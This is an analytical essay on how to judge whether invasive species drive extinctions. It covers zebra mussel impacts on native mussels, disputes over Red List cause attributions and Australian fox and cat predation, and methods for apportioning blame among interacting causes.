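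The multiplication by ten is the weakest step. The increase ranges from 3-fold to 47-fold, mainly because the earlier rates differ so much, while the later rates are fairly similar. The table provides no evidence that zebra mussels multiply the existing rate by a fixed amount. All five places also had dense zebra mussels, and some of the later rates spread about four years of losses over a whole decade. The Mississippi forecast needed an estimate of how much of the basin zebra mussels would occupy at such densities, though Ricciardi and colleagues did recognise that many streams are too small to support them in large numbers.

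The table is more useful for Gurevitch and Padilla's question because it shows that zebra mussels can cause severe losses even in a community that was not already in decline. Presque Isle Bay had 18 native species in one of the most stable communities in the Great Lakes, and had been losing less than 2% of its species per decade. After the invasion, it lost half of them within four years. Oneida Lake had been losing species almost seven times as fast before the invasion and fared about the same afterward. Western Lake Erie, which had the worst record before the invasion, lost all its species, so earlier damage may have contributed there.

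### Twenty-eight years on the Hudson

The Hudson has the longest detailed record. Zebra mussels appeared there in 1991, and David Strayer and his colleagues sampled the native mussels every summer from 1992 to 2017, using a mechanical grab to scoop up the riverbed at 44 sites. By 1998 the river had lost about 640 million native mussels, and Ricciardi and colleagues expected four of its five native species to disappear within a decade.

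For some years, earlier pessimism about the native mussels seemed excessive. Strayer and Malcom (2007), in *Effects of zebra mussels (Dreissena polymorpha) on native bivalves*, reported that all native bivalves had declined by 65–100% between 1992 and 1999. The four common ones had since stabilised or begun to recover, although zebra mussels were as numerous as ever. Simple statistical models projected that native bivalves might persist at about a tenth of their former density.

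In *Long-term responses of native bivalves (Unionidae and Sphaeriidae) to a Dreissena invasion*, Strayer and Malcom (2018) found that fingernail clams, a family of much smaller natives, had returned to their former density in the Hudson. Unionids were producing young again and adults were in better condition, but their numbers had not risen. Two of the three formerly common species had not appeared in samples for several years, and the third, *Elliptio complanata*, seemed close to disappearing. A grab sampler can miss a few survivors, but the 1998 expectation for the Hudson now looks roughly right, though the outcome came later than expected.

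Native mussel declines in the Hudson River followed the amount of water the zebra mussels filtered more closely than the number attached to native shells, so hunger probably did more damage than smothering. Removing zebra mussels by hand to conserve the natives would not give them more to eat.

Something other than zebra mussels now seems to be holding the unionids back. Young mussels hatch and grow but rarely reach adulthood, probably because predators eat them. Strayer, Hamilton and Malcom (2021) report in *Long-term increases in shell thickness in Elliptio complanata* that predators took many more young mussels after 2000 than in the early 1990s, and they suspect blue crabs. Zebra mussels had already reduced the natives to a remnant, which predators may now eliminate. The larger population of 1990 might have withstood the same predators, though the record cannot show that it would have.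 An ecologist who first visited the river in 2015 would have found adults in fair condition, plenty of young and heavy predation, and might well have blamed the crabs alone.

### Survivors in the Great Lakes

Native mussels have lasted longer in some places than the rates in the table imply. The Detroit River was the first large river in North America that zebra mussels invaded, and by 1998 biologists thought its native mussels were gone. *Limited co-existence of native unionids and invasive dreissenid mussels* describes a search of 56 sites there in the summer of 2019. The search found 220 live native mussels of 11 species at five sites, and empty shells of 31 species at 39 sites.

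If all 31 species were alive when the invasion began, a constant loss of 65.6% per decade would have left about one after thirty years. Some of the shells may be older than the invasion, which would make the expected number even lower. The survival of eleven species therefore suggests that most of the loss came early and that the rate then slowed, which a constant-rate formula cannot represent. The natives still fared very badly, since 220 animals are few for so large a river. *Multiple invasions decimate the most imperiled freshwater invertebrates* reports that most natives in Oneida Lake were dead by 1993 and that surveys have found none alive since 1995. It ranks the lake among the most severe cases.

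Zanatta, Bossenbroek and colleagues looked for native mussel refuges in Lake Erie and Lake St Clair 25 years after the invasion (*Distribution of Native Mussel (Unionidae) Assemblages in Coastal Areas of Lake Erie*, 2015). The best communities were in the St Clair delta, though numbers there were still falling. Others were in a bay at Presque Isle and in a few coastal wetlands and river mouths.

The pressure on the survivors may have eased. *Competitive Replacement of Invasive Congeners May Relax Impact on Native Species* reports on more than 4,000 natives collected from the lower Great Lakes region in 2011–2012. They carried far fewer invaders than natives did in the early 1990s, with an almost tenfold drop in the lower lakes. This is partly because the quagga mussel, a close relative of the zebra mussel, has replaced it in many places and attaches to natives less often. However, the most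 heavily coated natives had probably died long before the survey. Larson, Bailey and Evans (2022), in *Biofouling of a unionid mussel by dreissenid mussels in nearshore zones*, also hung caged natives in the lakes and found that fouling in Lake Erie increased each year from 2014 to 2016. If food matters as much as it did in the Hudson, natives may not recover even where fewer invaders attach to them.

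Healthy mussel beds remain in the region. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Northern Riffleshells are found in the Black River* (2026) describes a survey in Michigan near where searchers had last recorded the northern riffleshell in 1987. In 2025, divers found almost 1,200 live mussels of 13 species in about 444 square metres of riverbed. The count alone does not show whether these native mussels have resisted zebra mussels or simply avoided them.

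### What the earlier damage changed

In individual lakes and rivers, the zebra mussel is a driver. It quickly destroyed large native mussel populations, including some where few species were being lost, and the cleaning experiments confirm that the invader causes the harm. The case for blaming earlier damage is stronger for the loss of whole species. All the extinctions recorded by 2004 had other causes, although at the 12% per decade forecast in 1998, the Mississippi basin would have lost about 11 species by then. Some lag is likely, because old mussels can live for years after a population stops reproducing. Even so, the basin-wide rate is the least supported part of the forecast.

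Earlier damage to a native species can turn local losses from zebra mussels into extinction. Suppose a species has 100 populations and zebra mussels destroy 80% of them, leaving 20. If dams have already reduced the 100 to five, the same 80% loss leaves one, which a single chemical spill could wipe out. Although the dams destroyed 95 populations and the zebra mussels only four, the species would be much safer if either had been absent. The actual risk may be greater than this example suggests, because the surviving populations are not spread evenly. Ricciardi and colleagues counted 38 species unique to the Mississippi basin that live mainly in large rivers, where zebra mussels are likely to be densest, and 18 of them were already endangered or threatened.

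Dams also make the invasion worse. Zebra mussels formed dense colonies in every navigation lock on the main Mississippi, and the still water there sheltered their larvae and helped them spread downstream faster. Dams then block the fish that carry native mussel larvae, which keeps natives from recolonising places where they have died out. Zebra mussels also flourish in natural lakes, so they do not depend on dams, but along the Mississippi they have partly been back-seat drivers.

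Ricciardi and colleagues recommended breeding the rarest species in captivity, finding places where zebra mussels stay scarce, and restoring whole watersheds. Small streams are probably the best place to start restoration. Few zebra mussels can live there, so restored native populations have a good chance of lasting.

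## The dispute over which extinctions invaders caused

Researchers could test whether zebra mussels were killing native mussels by cleaning them off the shells of living natives. No such test is possible on an extinct species, so specialists have to judge the cause from old records, museum specimens and the fate of similar species. They disagree about these judgements and about how to count them.

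### How a cause enters the record

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the main global record, the Red List of Threatened Species. Its assessors choose causes for each species from a standard list of 12 broad threats, such as agriculture, pollution, or hunting and harvesting. One category combines invasive species with troublesome native species and diseases. Assessors can choose several causes without weighting them, and they have chosen none for many extinct species.

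Sometimes the written part of an entry gives a cause of extinction that the coded part lacks. In 2003 no extinct bird on the list had a coded cause. But according to its written entry, the robust white-eye of Australia's Lord Howe Island was common before 1918 and declined rapidly to extinction after black rats arrived.

In their 2004 paper, Gurevitch and Padilla counted the extinct species that had an invader as a coded cause. They found ten out of 762 (1.3%), all of them land plants, and concluded that the importance of invaders in extinctions was unproven.

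Clavero and García-Berthou (2005), in *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions*, objected that only 39 of the 762 species had any coded cause of extinction. The ten species attributed to invaders make up 26% of those 39. Clavero and García-Berthou then read the full entries for the 680 extinct animals and found a cause for 170. Invaders were a cause for 91 of these and the only cause for 34.

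The 2017 edition of the Red List, much fuller than earlier ones, included 935 plants and animals that were extinct, possibly extinct or surviving only in captivity. Assessors named non-native species as a cause for 300 of them, including 126 for which they named no other cause, and named no cause for 461.

| What was counted | Species | Share of all extinct species | Share of those with a stated cause |
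|---|---|---|---|
| Gurevitch and Padilla: invader a coded cause | 10 | 1.3% of 762 | 26% of 39 |
| Clavero and García-Berthou: invader a cause (animals only) | 91 | 13% of 680 | 54% of 170 |
| Clavero and García-Berthou: invader the only cause (animals only) | 34 | 5% of 680 | 20% of 170 |
| 2017 Red List: non-native species a cause | 300 | 32% of 935 | 63% of 474 |
| 2017 Red List: non-native species the only cause | 126 | 13% of 935 | 27% of 474 |

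Dividing the number of species harmed by invaders by all extinct species assumes that invaders harmed none of the species with no stated cause, while dividing by only those with a stated cause assumes that invaders harmed the same proportion of the others. The 2005 count gave no cause for 510 of 680 extinct animals, so the true share could range from 13% (91 of 680), if invaders harmed none of those 510, to 88% (601 of 680), if they harmed all of them. The second denominator is better for the 2003 data, because the birds with no stated cause included some of the best-documented extinctions. It still involves a guess about the other species, since those whose extinction was recorded may have died out differently from those that vanished unseen.

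Between the two editions, the share of all extinct species blamed on invaders rose much more than the share among species with a stated cause. Much of the apparent growth in the role of invaders therefore seems to come from assessors listing causes for extinctions that previously had none listed.

In these counts, the "leading cause" is the one assessors named most often. In the 2005 count, they named invaders for 91 animal species, habitat destruction for 82 and harvesting for 77. These figures total 250 for only 170 species because many species had more than one cause. If habitat destruction caused most of a species' decline and rats killed the last few animals, each cause would still count once. The Red List figures can therefore show how often an invader was a cause or the only cause, but not how often it was the main one.

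The ranking also depends on which groups of species a researcher includes. Bellard and colleagues (2016) counted any listed cause and placed invaders second overall, behind hunting and harvesting, though first for vertebrates. Invaders came first overall in the 2017 data, which covered more kinds of animal, including spiders and millipedes. The share of extinctions blamed on invaders had fallen in every group included in both counts except birds.

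### Foxes, cats and Australia's lost mammals

Australia has the worst recent record of mammal extinctions of any country. The usual explanation blames introduced cats and foxes. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (Woinarski, Legge and colleagues, 2026), the best-known defence of that explanation, puts the total at 40 or more species since European colonisation began in 1788, over a third of the world's modern mammal extinctions. Europeans introduced cats in 1788, and cats now live in every habitat on the continent. Foxes became established after introductions in the 1870s and occupy about 70% of Australia, but are absent from Tasmania and the tropical north.

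In *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, Wallach and Lundgren (2025) found that experts blamed foxes or cats for 68% of the 25 Australian mammal extinctions on the Red List and for the decline of 57% of the country's threatened mammals. All seven broad reviews they identified relied on expert opinion. In one of these, Doherty and colleagues graded the harm to each species but recorded no evidence for 29 of the 38 species they listed as harmed by foxes and 46 of the 54 they listed as harmed by cats.

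Wallach and Lundgren then gathered 331 studies of threatened mammals and foxes or cats. Many showed only that the predators eat a species, which does not establish that they are reducing its population. Others reported what happened after people laid poison bait, without checking whether the predators had declined. For 76% of the species whose decline experts attributed to foxes, and 80% of those whose decline they attributed to cats, Wallach and Lundgren found no supporting study with data on both predator and prey populations.

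The evidence that an invasive predator threatens a native species can be thin. The Australian government rates foxes and cats as a very high threat to the mountain pygmy possum, but the only support Wallach and Lundgren found was possum remains in the predators' droppings. The lack of a study doesn't show that a predator is harmless, so their percentages measure how often ecologists have done the right research more than how often the experts are wrong.

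Nearly half of the better studies (27% for foxes and 55% for cats) did not support the attribution. These were the studies that had population data, covered more than one site or population, included some comparison and considered at least one rival cause. None compared treated and untreated places both before and after a change in predators.

### What the timing shows

If a predator wiped out a population, it must have arrived first. Wallach and Lundgren compared the last confirmed records of 164 lost populations with maps of the predators' spread:

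| | Blamed on foxes | Blamed on cats |
|---|---|---|
| Last record before the predator's earliest estimated arrival | 35.4% | 1.2% |
| Order uncertain | 8.2% | 18.4% |
| Could not confirm that the predator came first | 43.6% | 19.6% |

In a shorter account for general readers, Wallach and Lundgren point out that the last mainland record of the banded hare-wallaby, for example, predates the first known foxes there by 4–30 years. They do not claim that such records rule out foxes as a cause, because the records are patchy.

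The records are also biased against finding that predators caused the losses. An animal can survive for decades after its last record, especially in a desert that few collectors visit, and a fox can live in a district for years before anyone reports it. Both gaps make the loss look earlier, relative to the predator's arrival, than it was.

Woinarski and colleagues replotted the dates and found only two last records from before cats arrived. Both came from undated bones that Wallach and Lundgren had entered as 1788 and 1789. The new graph used the earliest possible date for the cats' arrival, which made last records more likely to fall after it. A statistical model that included the uncertainty gave a similar result, with the last record coming an average of 41 years after cats arrived (95% interval 35–48 years).

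This makes it very likely that cats usually came first, but 41 years is long enough for much else to change. European settlers also brought livestock and rabbits, cleared land and disrupted Aboriginal burning. A loss that followed the arrival of cats may therefore also have followed several other possible causes.

For foxes, the average gap was 4 years, with an interval from 2.5 years before their arrival to 11.4 years after. Woinarski and colleagues suggest that cats had already eliminated some populations, or that foxes killed others too quickly for the dates to show whether foxes arrived first. Both explanations are possible, but neither makes the average evidence that foxes caused the losses.

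Local histories are better evidence. In each district of New South Wales, bettongs, small relatives of kangaroos, disappeared within five years of the fox's arrival. In the 1920s the museum collector Charles Hoy reported the loss of most native mammals on the Eyre Peninsula. He blamed mainly foxes, which had been plentiful there for only three or four years. He could have been wrong about the cause, but the events were recent enough for him to be a good witness to their order. Aboriginal accounts often show that mammals survived long after their last scientific record, yet only 9 of the 178 dates in Wallach and Lundgren's dataset came from such sources.

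Long coexistence with a predator is evidence only against that predator's role in an extinction. Wallach and Lundgren note that eastern barred bandicoots shared the mainland with cats for over 150 years before dying out there. The two still coexist in Tasmania, which has no foxes. This is evidence that cats alone were not enough to cause the mainland extinction, and it fits quite well with foxes having played an important role.

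### Correlations, fences and islands

Wallach and Lundgren also asked whether threatened mammals are scarcer where or when predators are more numerous. They pooled 45 sets of counts covering 14 species. The average correlation with fox numbers was about −0.4, but it was clear only in comparisons between places, not over time. The average correlation with cat numbers was slightly positive and not statistically significant.

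Woinarski and colleagues reply that the lack of a negative correlation proves little. In the Australian desert, rain increases both the native mammals and the predators that eat them, so the two can rise and fall together even while cats are killing many of the mammals. The most vulnerable species are also missing from the data because they have already gone. These are good objections to using the correlations to defend cats, but they also make such correlations weak evidence for either side.

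Fenced reserves offer a sharper contrast, because predators are either present or absent. Conservationists have built or identified a network of 140 fenced areas and islands free of cats and foxes. It holds 250 populations of native mammals that are highly vulnerable to these predators. Species released there mostly flourish, while releases elsewhere mostly fail without intensive predator control.

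The burrowing bettong once lived across more than a million square kilometres of the mainland but later survived only on islands. People have returned it to the mainland, but only to fenced areas without foxes where cats are absent or heavily suppressed. This is hard to reconcile with the passenger model, under which excluding these predators should make little difference.

Wallach and Lundgren raise several objections to this evidence. Reserves differ from the surrounding land in other ways, and at least one well-studied fence, at Arid Recovery in South Australia, also keeps out rabbits. Native predators can also cause a reintroduction to fail. Above all, a released group of 50 bettongs, for example, may die out under predation that a wild population of 50,000 would have survived, so failed releases could lead researchers to overestimate the effect foxes had a century ago.

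Some results from the fenced areas are harder to dismiss. Foxes that broke in killed 36–77% of the bettongs, even when rabbits were 700 times as numerous. This counts against Wallach and Lundgren's argument that predators normally switch to common prey as a species becomes rare, which would give the last survivors some relief. Another study found that plains rats, which could pass freely through a reserve's fence, became abruptly scarce just outside it. Wallach and Lundgren accept that predators were evidently responsible, but note that the study had only one line of traps.

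Comparing islands with the mainland gives evidence about the original losses. The greater and lesser stick-nest rats both disappeared from the mainland. The greater survived because it also lived on islands that cats and foxes never reached, while the lesser had no such refuge and is extinct. Woinarski and colleagues list three similar pairs, among bettongs, bandicoots and hare-wallabies. Islands also escape other mainland changes, so the pattern alone does not identify predators as the cause. On St Francis Island, however, people released cats to get rid of a small bettong that came into the homestead for scraps, and the bettong died out.

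The size of the lost animals also suggests predation. Extinctions seem to have been concentrated among mammals weighing between 35 grams and 5.5 kilograms, a suitable size of prey for foxes and cats. Some researchers dispute this pattern, but Wallach and Lundgren know of no other explanation for it. If the pattern is valid, they consider it the most compelling evidence that these predators caused extinctions.

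Foxes and cats were therefore probably a major cause of most of the mainland losses. The evidence is much weaker for any particular species that nobody studied while it was alive, and some of the threats listed for living species look implausible. Assessors have named foxes and cats as threats to the platypus, a bat and a tree-dwelling possum, although neither predator regularly hunts animals that swim, fly or live in trees.

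Even strong evidence against the predators does not show that they acted alone. Woinarski and colleagues accept that fire, grazing, land clearing, disease and the killing of dingoes all contributed, and probably made predation worse in many places. For example, thick ground cover can let native mammals live alongside cats, but livestock and severe fires remove it. This habitat damage then increases the harm each cat does, which is the functional pathway of the interacting-drivers model. The two predators would still be drivers, but managers could help native mammals by restoring cover as well as by killing cats.

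### Slow extinctions and easy suspects

Extinction counts miss native species that an invasion will eventually wipe out but that still survive. Gilbert and Levine (2013) argued in *Plant invasions and extinction debts* that extinctions can happen long after a plant invasion. An invader may leave a native plant only scattered, poor sites that are too small and far apart to sustain it indefinitely but large enough for it to survive for a long time.

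Suppose an invasive grass confines a native wildflower to 50 patches, and 2% of the remaining patches die out each year without new ones forming. The number left after *t* years is

patches = 50 × 0.98^t

After a century, between six and seven patches remain, so the Red List records no extinction. An ecologist counting extinctions at that point would find that the grass had caused none. But the grass has already made extinction almost certain, and the last patch is expected to disappear after about 194 years.

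The delay also makes the cause of an extinction harder to identify. By year 194, the climate and the surrounding farms will have changed, and assessors may blame whatever killed the last patch. Local losses can reveal the harm earlier, as they did with zebra mussels.

The other bias exaggerates the role of invaders. An abundant invader is easy to notice, while a change in burning practices a century ago may leave little trace. Cats now live throughout mainland Australia, so every declining native mammal there lives alongside them. Their presence therefore provides almost no information about the cause of a decline, but it makes them a plausible cause for an assessor to record.

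Red List assessors may judge native species by a different standard from non-native ones when assigning causes of extinction. In the 2017 edition, they blamed native species for 28 extinctions, and in every case they also named another cause. They blamed non-native species alone for 126. Assessors may look for a further cause only when the species they blame is native. But the difference could also be real, because native species have usually lived beside their victims for a long time and may need a disturbance before they become destructive.

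Invasion biologists deny that their field treats every introduced species as harmful. Simberloff et al. (2024) say that this bias has never been one of its core principles, and that most non-native species have not yet been studied enough to judge their effects. This answers the charge against the field's principles but does not explain how assessors choose a cause for a particular extinction when the evidence is poor.

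Nobody has measured the two biases on a common scale, so researchers cannot assume that they cancel out. They also affect different invaders. The lag matters most for long-lived natives and for invaders that compete with them. Hasty blame is most likely where an invader is widespread and the native species vanished before anyone studied it.

### Predators on islands and plants on continents

The passenger argument does little to weaken the case that introduced predators caused extinctions on islands. Many island animals, such as the robust white-eye, were abundant until the predator arrived and then disappeared quickly. If the predator was only a passenger, some other cause must have struck at the same time. The brown tree snake eliminated more than half of the native bird and lizard species on Guam.

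A few predators account for a large part of the global total of animal extinctions blamed on non-native species. People introduced the rosy wolfsnail to many Pacific islands to control another snail, but it hunted native snails instead. Biologists hold it directly responsible for the extinction of at least 134 snail species. If the 2017 Red List data include all of them, this one predator contributed to about half of the 261 extinctions in the total. The total is therefore a poor guide to the effect of an average invader.

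Woinarski and colleagues do not attribute nine of Australia's 40 lost mammals to cats or foxes. But they blame other invaders for five of those nine, all from Christmas Island or Lord Howe Island, citing black rats or an introduced snake, in some cases together with disease.

The argument matters far more for plants that compete with other plants on continents. Earlier changes can make such plants dominant, as in the oak savanna and the grazed Californian grassland, so their dominance today is little reason to assume that they caused an extinction.

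Assessors named non-native species as a cause for 39 of the 153 extinct plants in the 2017 edition, but those species can include rats and grazing animals as well as rival plants. Competing plants seem to have contributed to few extinctions so far, so accepting the passenger argument would not remove many from the record. The argument matters mainly for forecasts about plants that are declining now. Those forecasts call for caution because extinctions may lag, and a short list of past extinctions does not show that the surviving plants are safe.

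### The charge of denialism

The Australian dispute became unusually bitter. In January 2026 the Biodiversity Council, an expert group founded by 11 universities, issued a press release, *Cats and foxes did it*, presenting the reply to Wallach and Lundgren as a refutation of "invasive species denialism". Woinarski said their case was so flawed that neither a scientific journal nor the popular media should have given it legitimacy.

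Ricciardi and Ryan (2018), in *Invasive species denialism revisited*, define science denialism as the use of rhetorical tactics and the systematic rejection of evidence to cast doubt on a scientific consensus. It makes there seem to be a legitimate debate when there is none. Those who use the label fear that if the public comes to doubt that foxes and cats matter, governments may stop controlling them, and some of the surviving mammals could disappear.

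The reply also links the review to compassionate conservation, a movement that opposes killing animals to protect others and that Wallach has supported in print. Readers may reasonably want to know this, but it does not affect whether the dates and correlations are right.

Wallach and Lundgren said in their 2025 paper that they wanted to find out whether the evidence matched the confidence of the consensus, not to prove or disprove that foxes and cats cause extinctions. They published a summary for every species so that readers could check their work. Others who question the harm that cats do have rejected comparisons with the tobacco industry and climate denial as false, and say they too care about wildlife.

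The label, as Ricciardi and Ryan define it, fits this review badly. Wallach and Lundgren report the negative correlation with foxes, accept reasonable evidence that cats suppress the brush-tailed rabbit-rat on the Tiwi Islands, and openly state which facts count most against their view. Their answer to what caused the extinctions, "we do not know", is too sceptical given the evidence from islands and fences. They also give too little weight to Aboriginal testimony. These are errors of judgement that other scientists can correct with evidence.

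The critics also made mistakes. A summary table in their reply says the original study found that most extinctions came before the predators arrived, but the study reported that 31% of the records failed to confirm that the predators came first. The press release said a reanalysis showed that every population was lost after cats arrived, but the loss dates were the dates of each population's last record, and the graph used the earliest possible date for the cats' arrival.

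The label "denialism" has since been used in a separate argument about pet cats. The Biodiversity Council's *Denialism doesn't change the reality that roaming pet cats are a scourge* (2026) criticises a different group of researchers, mostly from the Australian Pet Welfare Foundation and the University of Queensland, who had published 11 years of records from wildlife rescue centres in New South Wales. Few of the injured animals in those records were victims of cats.

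The Council's objection to the data is sound. A cat usually eats a small animal out of sight, so hardly any victims reach a rescue centre. Fox attacks were almost absent from the same records, although foxes certainly kill wildlife. The researchers warned in the paper against using rescue data to judge how much different threats matter ecologically, but the Council says that a university press release and news reports went further. The Council's argument about what the records can show does not depend on the word "denialism".

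## How to divide blame among causes that interact

Red List assessors can name several causes for one extinction, but they do not record how much each contributed. Each cause's contribution may have no single value, even after an experiment has measured every effect. In the invented factorial experiment, intact plots held 100 native plants without the invader and 90 with it, while disturbed plots held 60 without it and 30 with it. Plots with both causes therefore held 70 fewer plants than plots with neither. The invader's share of that loss could be counted as 10 plants, its effect in intact plots, or 30, its effect in disturbed plots.

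One way to answer is to take away each cause while leaving the other:

no invader: 60 − 30 = 30 plants regained, or 30/70 ≈ 43% of the loss

no disturbance: 90 − 30 = 60 plants regained, or 60/70 ≈ 86% of the loss

These avoidable shares add up to more than 100% (129%) because the two causes interact. On the simplest reading, 20 plants died only because both causes were present. Removing either cause would have saved them, so both shares include them.

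### Averaging over both orders

To get shares that add up to 100%, someone has to decide how to divide the 20 plants. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group gains or loses together, adds the causes one at a time in every possible order. Each cause's share is the average loss it adds:

| Order of arrival | Loss added by the invader | Loss added by the disturbance |
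|---|---|---|
| Invader first | 100 − 90 = 10 | 90 − 30 = 60 |
| Disturbance first | 60 − 30 = 30 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Average | 20 (29%) | 50 (71%) |

With two causes, this method assigns each one the loss it causes alone plus half the loss from their interaction. The invader's share is 10 + 10 = 20, and the disturbance's is 40 + 10 = 50.

Nothing in the experiment supports an equal split. Averaging gives both orders the same weight, but fire ants, for example, usually arrive after ploughing. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, propose dividing the total along a single sequence instead. If disturbance comes first, it gets 40 and the invader gets 30. This method follows the actual history, when it is known, but assigns the whole interaction to the later cause. The averaged shares also depend on the scale of measurement.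 If the calculation uses proportions, so that every halving counts the same, the invader's share rises from 29% to 33%.

Epidemiologists divide disease among risk factors in the same way and call the result an average attributable fraction. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, calculated it for ten risk factors for stroke. They averaged over a random sample of the possible orders rather than all 3,628,800. They also accounted for the effect of one cause on another, which the simple calculation ignores. A better diet, for example, lowers blood pressure as well as reducing the risk of stroke directly.

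The division of blame also changes if the invader is a back-seat driver that could never have established without the disturbance. An undisturbed plot would then have no invader and would hold 100 plants. Removing the disturbance first regains all 70 lost plants, leaving none to attribute to the invader. Removing the invader first regains 30, and removing the disturbance then regains the other 40. Averaging over the two orders now attributes 55 plants to the disturbance and 15 to the invader, although the four plot counts have not changed.

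The best defence of averaging is that it treats the causes alike and always accounts for the whole loss. This is a good reason to use it for splitting a bill, but a weaker one for believing that the invader actually killed 20 plants.

### Shares with no upper limit

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman set out a model that explains why the shares can add up to more than 100%. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005), Rothman and Greenland define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease. Each condition in the set is a component cause. A disease can have several sufficient causes, and the same component can belong to more than one of them.

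Their example uses hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

If people who both smoke and drink had never smoked, their rate would be 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. If they had never drunk alcohol, it would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. Each figure is an attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. The two add up to more than 100% because some cases needed both exposures. With more component causes there can be more overlap, so the total has no upper limit.

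When causes interact, the shares attributed to each can add up to more than 100%. In the 1970s an unpublished paper by scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Some critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet and alcohol and objected that far less than 40% was left over. The estimate may have been too high, but this objection fails because smoking and asbestos can both be causes of the same case of cancer. Similarly, invaders can be responsible for more than 20% of a decline even if habitat loss is responsible for 80%.

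Attributable fractions have no fixed total, but they still rank causes by how much harm each one's absence would have prevented. They cannot divide harm into explained and unexplained shares. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* reports that people have used an attributable fraction of about 25% for the major breast cancer risk factors to imply that the other 75% is unexplained. But the cases in the 25% also had other component causes, many of them unknown.

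More seriously, the fractions can miss a cause altogether. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, point out that if a person acquires two complete sufficient causes of a disease, removing one does not prevent the disease. A true cause can then look harmless. Something similar happened in the invented example of deer and an invader. Fencing alone regained 20 of the 60 lost plants and weeding alone regained 10, so the avoidable shares added up to only 50%.

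### Lewontin on variance

Many ecologists measure the importance of a cause by how much of the variation between sites it explains. They usually use analysis of variance, which divides that variation into a part for each factor and a part for their interaction. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) argued that these parts do not measure what each cause contributed.

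If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But when one man prepares the mortar and his partner sets the bricks in it, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick cannot show who built more of the wall. For the same reason, Lewontin thought it meaningless to split a person's height into a part due to genes and a part due to environment. Analysis of variance avoids this problem only by explaining something different, namely how individuals in one population differ from the average. Those differences depend on which genes and environments are common there.

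The invented plots show how much this matters. Suppose half the plots on each kind of ground have the invader, and vary only the proportion of ground that people have disturbed:

| Plots disturbed | Variation due to the invader | Variation due to disturbance | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 83% | 3% |
| 95% | 63% | 36% | 1% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The harm that the invader and the disturbance do to a plot is the same in every row. Disturbance explains less of the variation as it spreads, because fewer intact plots remain for comparison. Where every plot is disturbed, it explains none, although each plot still loses at least 40 plants to it. Likewise, cats explain little of the variation across mainland Australia because they live everywhere.

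Eliminating a source of variation does not always reduce the total variance, either. With half the plots disturbed and half invaded, the variance in the number of native plants is 750. If the invader spreads to every plot, its presence no longer varies, but the variance in native plants rises to 900.

Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The four plot counts are a small table of that kind. He accepted that analysis of variance can show how causes work only when their effects add up. If plots with both causes had kept 50 plants instead of 30, the invader would account for a loss of 10 plants and the disturbance for a loss of 40 by every method so far.

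Defenders of linear methods often say that adding effects is a reasonable first approximation. Lewontin replied that this holds only near the average of the population studied, and that a small interaction over a narrow range of conditions is little evidence of how causes interact under other conditions. He extended the criticism to path analysis. The Guadiana researchers partly answered it by testing for an interaction and finding none that was significant.

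Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, agrees that nobody can divide responsibility for a single case between genes and environment, but thinks one factor may still be responsible for more of the variation across a population. He also argues, however, that analysis of variance measures this responsibility badly. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for confusing effects with measurable factors. "Environment" in an analysis of variance may be only the name of a site, and finding out what about the site matters takes further research. This criticism is fair, but it gives no reason to trust the percentages more.

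### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, take a different approach, which asks how close a cause came to being decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one supporter's vote mattered. Their degree of responsibility is

responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

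where *N* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the cause. Each supporter has a responsibility of 1 in the close election and 1/6 in the landslide. Anything that is not a cause at all has a responsibility of 0.

In its basic form, the measure applies to an event that either happens or does not, so in the plant example someone has to choose a threshold. The choice changes the result:

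| Event | Invader | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 95 plants left | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fewer than 70 plants left | 0 | 1 |
| Fewer than 40 plants left | 1 | 1 |

Either cause alone takes the plot's native population below 95, so each is decisive only if the other is absent. Disturbance alone takes it below 70, but the invader alone does not. Only the two together take it below 40. A conservation law that sets a minimum population size could therefore make the invader fully responsible or not responsible at all, depending on the minimum.

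There is some evidence that the measure matches how people think. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of findings from the social sciences, describes experiments in which people judged how responsible individuals were for a group's result in a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgements better than asking whether the result would have been different without the individual, and better than a measure based on how far off each person's count was. Agreement with ordinary judgement is useful in a court or a negotiation, but ordinary judgement about interacting causes may be poor.

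Chockler and Halpern raise objections of their own. The only voter in a 1–0 election and each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election get a responsibility of 1, although each of the 100 seems to share it with 99 others. They mention work on a version based on the Shapley value that might distinguish the two cases. They also imagine a porch that can hold only 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another dumps 100. The measure rates the two people equally. Weighting each person by the size of their load, as Chockler and Halpern suggest, would not help here, because the porch would have stood if either person had stayed away, so both are fully responsible by definition.

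### Three questions about one loss

These methods disagree partly because "cause" has several uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes predicting what will follow from certain conditions, explaining what has already happened, and deciding how far people are responsible for it. When a native species declines, people may want to know what explains the loss, what they could change to prevent it, or who should be held responsible.

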